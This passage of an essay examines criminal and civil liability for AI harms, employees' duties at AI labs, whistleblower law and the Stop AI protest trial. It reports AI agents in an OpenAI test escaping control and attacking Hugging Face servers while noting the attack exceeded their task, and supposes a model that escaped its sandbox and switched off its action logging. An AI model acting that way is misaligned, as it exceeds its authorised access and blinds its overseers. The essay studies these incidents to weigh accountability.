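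Two recent suits over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, describe conduct closer to Backpage's. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice* (2026) reports that in November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and X Corp., which runs the social network X. Both states allege that Grok's makers chose weak safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, and Virginia alleges that the makers saw sexualised images of real people as a market opportunity. The suits also allege that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the same centre for missing children, which could not act on 90% of them. The suits are civil and the allegations unproven, but a prosecutor who could prove them would have some evidence of purpose.

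### Treating an AI system as an employee

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) proposes that courts treat some algorithms as a company's employees. If a company had substantial control over an algorithm and gained substantial benefits from it, the company would be liable for what the algorithm did as though a human employee had done it. Without this rule, a bank could avoid guilt by replacing a dishonest trader with software that did the same things.

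OpenAI would probably meet both conditions. It built the agents, ran them on its own systems, could switch them off, and wanted the test results. It had lost control of what they were doing by 11 July, but an employer also loses control of a salesman who starts taking bribes, and can still be liable for what he does.

The court would still need to find a guilty mind. Slabe explains that Diamantis would infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct, but objects that such a pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove. It might be less difficult in this case, because about 700 agents joined the attack and some noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

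Slabe also makes a stronger objection, that if the agents' conduct simply counts as OpenAI's, the company is equally guilty however good its safeguards are. American law already treats companies this way when their human employees commit crimes, but a company can't interview an AI model or check its references, and even the model's makers don't fully understand it.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm

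Slabe proposes a new offence instead, based on a recent English law about fraud. Under that law, a large organisation is guilty if somebody associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. For AI, the prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute. The prosecution would not have to show that the system knew or intended anything.
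2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Using it inside the company would count as deploying it.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, assisting or encouraging such harm. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. Reversing the burden makes sense because the company has most of the evidence. Without the defence, courts would convict companies that had done everything right, so a conviction would no longer show wrongdoing.

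American defendants would probably challenge the reversed burden. The Supreme Court lets legislatures require a defendant to prove a defence, but not to disprove part of the crime. OpenAI could argue that carelessness is an essential part of this crime, so the state should have to prove it.

### Slabe's offence and the Hugging Face incident

No court could apply the new offence to the July 2026 incident, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. But the incident shows how a trial for that offence might go.

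OpenAI clearly developed the agents and used them internally. Whether the agents did enough harm depends on the threshold, which Slabe does not set. The cost of cleaning up 41 servers would probably meet a threshold of $100,000, but it would fall far short of the $1 billion in property damage that the Future of Life Institute uses in its civil bill. A high threshold would also defeat part of the proposal's purpose. Slabe asks how many near misses the public will tolerate, but a company cannot be punished for a near miss under an offence that requires harm, however careless it was.

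OpenAI's defence would have some support, since the company had tested the sandbox and fixed the flaws it knew of before it resumed testing. But it had not run its monitoring software on these tests, and had received warnings in May, June and July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the attack only after somebody had notified the FBI.

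OpenAI would probably lose, because it would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable. It also could not defend itself by arguing that no single employee knew enough, because the court would examine the company's procedures and ask why news of what one team saw in May never reached the people who restarted the tests in July. This is the main advantage of the proposal over existing law.

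The words "developed and deployed" may be too narrow, though. Anthropic's models entered outside systems partly because of a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular. Under that wording, Anthropic could face a charge but Irregular could not, because it had not developed the models.

### Criminal investigations in Florida and France

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Prosecutors had read ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person.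 Because it isn't, prosecutors need to find fault in OpenAI or its staff. They have demanded the company's policies on users' threats, its organisational charts and a list of everyone who works on ChatGPT.

OpenAI denies responsibility. A spokeswoman quoted in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. If the conversations match that description, it would be very hard to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen.

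The inquiry was still open in September, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026), and no charges had been reported by early December. Uthmeier has also proposed a law to punish companies that own, control or distribute an AI product that takes part in a crime. The penalties would include fines, payments to victims and suspension of business in the state. The proposal suggests that Uthmeier doubts that existing law is enough. Legislators are unlikely to consider it before March.

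French prosecutors have gone further by pursuing executives as well as companies. They are investigating X over its algorithms, child sexual abuse images and Grok's output, according to Newsday. Grok had generated sexual deepfakes of real people. It had also written that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection with Zyklon B, though it later corrected itself. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, did not appear for questioning in April.

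In May the prosecutors asked investigating judges to place both of them and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). Under French law, formal investigation makes someone an official suspect, which is well short of a conviction. In late August one of the prosecutors, Johanna Brousse, was again calling for this step against Musk in a forthcoming book (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026). Even if the judges agree, they may get little help from the United States. Fortune (2026) cites a report that the Justice Department refused to assist and accused France of using a criminal case to regulate an American business.

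### Investigations that are not criminal

Most other government action against AI companies is civil, even when it begins with a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify.

- Florida's September request to stop OpenAI from developing new models belongs to its civil suit of 1 June, as Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, reports. It is separate from the criminal inquiry.
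- Alabama opened an investigation in August over the Hugging Face incident, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Slabe notes that its subpoena relied on consumer-protection law.
- California also subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports, and then brought its civil suit in November.
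- A group of 42 state attorneys general has been examining OpenAI's advertising, its use of data and its treatment of children since June, according to Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. This is mainly a consumer-protection inquiry.

Delaware's inquiry is harder to classify as civil or criminal. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Justice served a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, a year after Delaware approved OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a for-profit company. A subpoena can serve either kind of inquiry, so it does not show that prosecutors are considering charges.

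### Objections to prosecuting AI companies

Prosecutors may charge whoever was nearest to the accident, as they did in Tempe. At OpenAI that would be the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the run. They would be easy to identify, whereas the public doesn't know who decided to leave the monitoring software off. Prosecutors can also choose a famous target for political reasons. When Uthmeier opened the Florida inquiry, he was a candidate in the November election. The inquiry may still be justified, but his candidacy is a reason to wait for the evidence.

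Prosecution could also discourage useful tests. A lab that never tested its models' hacking abilities could not lose control of them during a test, but would know less about the danger when it released them. Slabe answers that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about". That is too confident while there is no agreement on what precautions are reasonable, because a jury will judge the lab's precautions after an accident has made the danger look obvious. Legislators could reduce this problem by listing some precautions in advance, such as continuous monitoring. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision before switching safeguards off. Keeping these records should improve decisions, though some companies would write them mainly to persuade a jury.

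A more serious danger is that companies will hide problems, which civil liability also encourages. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching its own records, and its lawyers might have advised against looking if the findings could have led to a conviction. Employees could refuse to answer investigators' questions, since the US Constitution protects people, but not companies, from self-incrimination. A new offence would therefore need to come with compulsory reporting and lighter treatment for companies that report promptly. Current law may not require such reporting. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which found that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident.

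Finally, a fine may not hurt the people who made the decision. Uthmeier has conceded that you "can't lock up a company" (Perry 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed to sell shares in June, so a $100 million fine would cost its shareholders about 0.01% of that. Slabe replies that a conviction also damages officers' careers. A court could also, according to Slabe, withdraw a model or put the company on probation, and either order would matter more than the fine.

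Slabe's offence would still leave the officers unpunished. It could be combined with a rule like the one in Park's case. This rule would apply only to the few executives with real authority over testing, and the penalties would be small unless the prosecution proved knowledge. An executive who approved the restart on 7 July without asking about earlier warnings might then be fined, while one who knew about them and restarted the tests without adequate precautions might go to prison.

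## What responsibility asks of an employee

Most people at an AI lab will never face a prosecutor, but protesters already hold them responsible. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a demonstration over OpenAI's military contract where protesters treated the company's employees as complicit, chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked the slogan on the street outside its headquarters. Making the same demand of every employee is hard to defend.

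### How responsibility varies with the job

An employee's responsibility depends on what they know, how much their work contributes to the harm, whether they could prevent it, and what they would lose by refusing. An employee may, for example, know about the harm but be unable to prevent it. The judge advocate in the Zyklon B trial thought that the gassing technician's knowledge could not make him guilty if he had no influence over the supply of the gas.

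Imagine a lab that will release a new model in a week. During a test the model escaped from its sandbox and switched off the software that recorded its actions, and nobody has worked out why.

A cleaner at an AI lab may know as much about the general danger of AI as anyone who reads the news, but it would be silly to blame him for a model's release. He could do the same work at a bank, nothing about the model depends on it, and no manager would delay a release because he objected. Quitting might also mean missing the rent. But if he found a printout of the test results in a bin and realised that the company was hiding them, he would have the same duty as any passer-by to tell somebody.

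The training engineer made the model more capable, so she is much closer to the harm. She hasn't heard about the failed test, but she knows that her chief executive has warned of catastrophe, which is a good reason to ask what the tests found. She can't stop this release, but she can decline to work on the next model. Refusing is much harder for some engineers than others. An engineer with savings can take her time finding another job, while one on an American work visa may have 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country. They may deserve different amounts of blame for the same work, although neither faces anything like the threat of death that members of the International Law Commission discussed in 1950.

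The safety researcher ran the test and knows the most about it. Her work didn't make the model more dangerous, but the release may depend on her report. If she plays down the escape because her manager is in a hurry, she may contribute more to the harm than the engineer did. If she reports it accurately and the company overrules her, she has done the most important part of her job, though she may have a duty to do more if she thinks people will die.

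The executive can stop the release with one email, and a delay would cost him mostly money and pride. He is the most responsible of the four if he has read the report, and nearly as responsible if he took care not to. (In some industries a court can convict an officer without proof that he knew.)

The four do not share a fixed amount of blame, so the executive's guilt does not reduce the engineer's. Each person's responsibility can also change within a day. If the researcher tells the engineer about the test over lunch, the engineer now has to act on what she knows.

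### Refusing a task

The smallest step is to keep the job and decline one piece of work. This ends the employee's own part in it and can delay the project if few people have the necessary skills. In 2018 nine engineers at Google refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. Google postponed the feature but has since won large military contracts. The engineers delayed the feature and avoided working on it themselves, but they did not permanently change the company's direction.

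If an employee refuses a task, somebody else may do it, which raises the counterfactual defence again. The employee also loses goodwill and may lose the job. California law protects employees who refuse to do something illegal, but most of what worries people at AI labs is legal. American employers can generally dismiss someone for refusing a lawful task.

### Objecting inside the company

An internal objection can change a decision while it is still easy to change. Saunders and several colleagues, for example, persuaded OpenAI to tighten its draft rules on dangerous models. Even if the objection fails, a manager who has received it in writing can no longer claim ignorance. The researcher in the example should therefore put her concern in writing, address it to the person who can stop the release, and say what would resolve it.

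Employees can face serious consequences even when they raise concerns only inside the company. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and shared it with members of the board. He says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this and, when it dismissed him in 2024, cited the memo as a major reason. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to the dismissal. He also says the company accused him of leaking for sharing a document with outside researchers.

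Employees have more influence when many of them object together. In April 2025 about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were reportedly seeking to join a union, partly because of the company's defence work. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their own employers to keep the same limits. OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon within days. It then added wording about surveillance of Americans after both the public and its staff criticised it, so it is hard to know how much the letter achieved.

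### Telling a regulator or the public

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories involved legal conduct. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

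The letter came after journalists revealed in May that departing OpenAI employees would lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to organise the letter, had refused to make the promise, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Within days of the reports, OpenAI dropped the terms and let former employees keep their shares.

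Publicity worked quickly there because anybody could understand the complaint. A dispute over whether a monitoring method is reliable would be much harder to explain to a newspaper, and readers couldn't check it. A regulator can order a company to hand over its test results, so it is usually the better place to take a technical concern, provided that there is a regulator with the power and staff to act.

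### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said it dismissed them over a "breach of trust", after an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

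The three reject this account. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out what each of them said in public:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. He said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
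- Wang said that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it.
- Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. Their joint letter of 8 October adds that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

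The letter also denies that the three leaked the concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model that *The Information* reported in September. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access. OpenAI told *Fortune*, which published Forlini's article, that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but did not say what they were.

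Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Both could be, because an employer can have a genuine rule about confidential information and enforce it most strictly against people whose work is inconvenient. The best evidence would be how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules. Wang's case also looks different from Korbak's, so one dismissal could be fair and another unfair. Whatever the motive, the secrecy hurts the staff who remain, because a researcher who has to talk to an outside evaluator next month doesn't know what she is allowed to say.

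### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written for this situation. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can also report a company for failing to follow its own framework. They must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

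The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety researcher in the example qualifies, but the training engineer probably doesn't, and a contractor does not. An older California law protects the engineer if she reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of law, but not if she reports a danger that is legal. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI staff who wanted to report the warnings of June 2026 would have had to argue that the warnings pointed to a risk that large, or that the company was violating SB 53.

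SB 53 also limits who may receive the report. An employee may go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. So even if Korbak's account is entirely accurate, SB 53 might not protect what he told METR, although it could protect a warning to his managers.

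European rules give whistleblowers more protection. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as employees. They may go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger. A company can't use a contract to take these rights away. But the rights apply only to breaches of EU law, and would probably be of little use to someone who works in San Francisco for an American company.

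The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps. It would cover contractors and former employees nationwide, and would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even where no law forbids the conduct. Employees could not sign these rights away or be forced to arbitrate disputes over them. The bill would protect reports to managers, regulators and Congress, but not to the press.

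Confidentiality agreements keep a good deal from the public. An employee can describe a suspected crime in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade-secret law. If she gives a reporter test results as evidence of that crime, the company can dismiss her and perhaps sue her. She can usually say in public that she thinks her employer is reckless, but she may not be free to show the evidence, so people have to take her word for it.

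### Resigning

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he thought the Allies needed an atomic bomb to deter Hitler from using one. In March he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one. His reason for taking part no longer applied, and he left on Christmas Eve.

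When the physicist Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project, American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets, and a box of his papers disappeared on the journey home. He had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not influence them. The project finished the bomb without him. In an essay four decades later, he recalled that some colleagues had wanted to see whether the theory worked and that others had feared for their careers.

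Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project in 1944 ended his own contribution and achieved almost nothing else at the time. Anyone who resigns in silence can expect roughly the same result. Rotblat's later work mattered more. He helped to found the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

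Employees of AI labs can be more open. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March 2026 over the Pentagon contract and said so publicly. In response to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, a senior colleague admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Neither resignation stopped a project, but Coxon's gave the public useful information. Besides losing her pay, a safety researcher who resigns can no longer see the test results, and her successor may be less willing to report them.

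### Staying under limits set in advance

An employee who thinks she can do good from inside a lab can decide in advance what would make her leave, as Saunders recommends. The limit has to be specific. "I will leave if the company becomes irresponsible" is nearly useless, because she will judge each new compromise by the last one. If her limit is "I will leave if we release a model that escaped during testing before anyone has explained why it escaped," she can tell in the week of the release whether it has been crossed. Telling a friend outside the company makes the limit harder to forget. The drawback is that she may have to leave just when her work seems most important.

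When one employee sets a limit on what they will do, the company has little reason to change its behaviour, but a limit that most of the staff share can be decisive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless it brought him back. He returned within five days. The staff were defending a chief executive rather than a safety rule, and they risked little because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, but the episode still shows how much power a lab's staff have when they act together.

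A company's limits on how its technology is used are weak if nobody can enforce them. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees complained in a letter about Google's military contracts, and in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons. An employee who had joined because of these promises would have needed to decide for herself what she would do if Google dropped them.

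### The claim that Nuremberg creates a duty to resist

Some campaigners think that responsibility requires more than withdrawal. In the 1980s, opponents of nuclear weapons argued that Nuremberg had given everyone a duty to resist their government's crimes, even by breaking the law. The London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal was an unofficial body with no legal power. Its *Individual Responsibility and Nuclear Weapons* argues that people must withdraw from anything they know breaches international law, even if they have to break their own country's law to do so. It relies partly on the Flick judgment, which held that international law binds private citizens as well as officials.

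The duty described so far is to stop taking part, and the Nuremberg judgments support it fairly well. The American law professor Francis Boyle went further, in an argument that the London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal adopts. He argued that if the German industrialists had prayed for peace in a factory that made ovens for the death camps, they would have had a valid defence to a charge of trespass.

Almost anyone would want to acquit people who did that, because the murders were certain and already under way, and calling the police would have been pointless. An ordinary necessity defence could take account of these facts without relying on Nuremberg. The judges at Nuremberg decided who was guilty of taking part in crimes. They did not have to decide what an outsider may do to stop one, and they punished nobody merely for failing to protest. At Hamburg, the bookkeeper who said he had known about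 the gassing appeared as a witness, not a defendant.

Under the Nuremberg principle, an employer's orders do not excuse an engineer who helps with an international crime. The principle allows participants to be punished, but it doesn't entitle other people to break the law, for example by smashing the company's servers. The law against receiving stolen goods likewise doesn't entitle anyone to break into a pawnshop. Since building a dangerous AI model is not an international crime, the principle does not yet apply to the engineer's ordinary work.

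### How judges answered anti-nuclear protesters

In November 1984, four peace activists used a jackhammer on the lid of a missile silo in Missouri. They argued that the missile was illegal under international law and that they had acted to prevent a nuclear war. An appeals court upheld their convictions in 1986, reasoning that people in a democracy have lawful ways to oppose a government's weapons.

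Another American appeals court gave the clearest answer on Nuremberg in 2001, in the case of a man who had entered a Navy range on the Puerto Rican island of Vieques and objected at his trial to nuclear submarines. The judges held that a person may break domestic law to avoid guilt under international law only if domestic law would force them to commit an international crime. A conscript whose officer orders him to shoot prisoners faces that conflict, because obeying would make him a murderer and disobeying may be mutiny. The man on Vieques did not face it, because no law required him to have anything to do with a submarine. An employee of an AI lab doesn't face it either, since she can resign without breaking any law.

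Protesters have occasionally been acquitted. In 1999 three women boarded a barge in Scotland that the navy used for research on its Trident nuclear submarines, and threw computers into the loch. The judge, Margaret Gimblett, accepted their argument from international law and told the jury to acquit. The acquittals stood, but in 2001 Scotland's High Court ruled that she had been wrong. It held that international law gave the women no right to damage property, and that the necessity defence requires an immediate danger and no reasonable legal alternative.

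### The Stop AI trial

Members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on developing advanced AI, have tried the same defence. On 22 February 2025 they chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, the police told them they could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

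Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer planned to argue necessity. The lawyer had also subpoenaed Sam Altman, but the court quashed the subpoena.

Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the jury convicted her on all four counts despite this defence and testimony on her behalf from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, with seven to be served. According to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she is believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting against the development of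 AI.

It is less clear how the defence failed. ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli report, describes the jury as unpersuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. But neither the District Attorney nor Gazetteer SF mentions whether the judge instructed the jury on necessity. The jurors may have rejected the defence or never had the option of acquitting her on that ground.

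She had little chance under Californian law either way. Simpson's *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes a ruling from 30 April 2026, less than two months before her sentencing. An animal-rights activist had entered poultry farms to expose conditions and remove birds. The court held that the necessity defense requires an emergency that threatens physical harm and leaves no legal alternative. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained their teams well in advance, which was evidence that they were not reacting to an emergency. There was also no evidence that the defendant had used a state procedure for reporting cruelty.

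Stop AI's blockade has the same weaknesses. The protesters had planned ahead, since they arrived with a chain and a large padlock, and the police had offered them a lawful place to protest. Blocking one door could hardly have prevented a catastrophe. Kaufmyn may be right about the danger and still fail this test, which requires that breaking this law at this moment was the only way to avert the harm.

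The court in the animal-rights case still reversed two of the activist's convictions, because the trial judge should have let the jury consider whether he sincerely but wrongly believed that necessity made his actions legal. A law professor and a former prosecutor had advised him that they were legal. An AI protester with similar advice might use this argument against a charge of trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, but it wouldn't work against the simpler charge of refusing to leave.

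By the time Kaufmyn was sentenced, she and her fellow organisers were shifting their attention from the companies to San Francisco's legislators. "They're the ones that need to stop those companies", she told Gazetteer SF.
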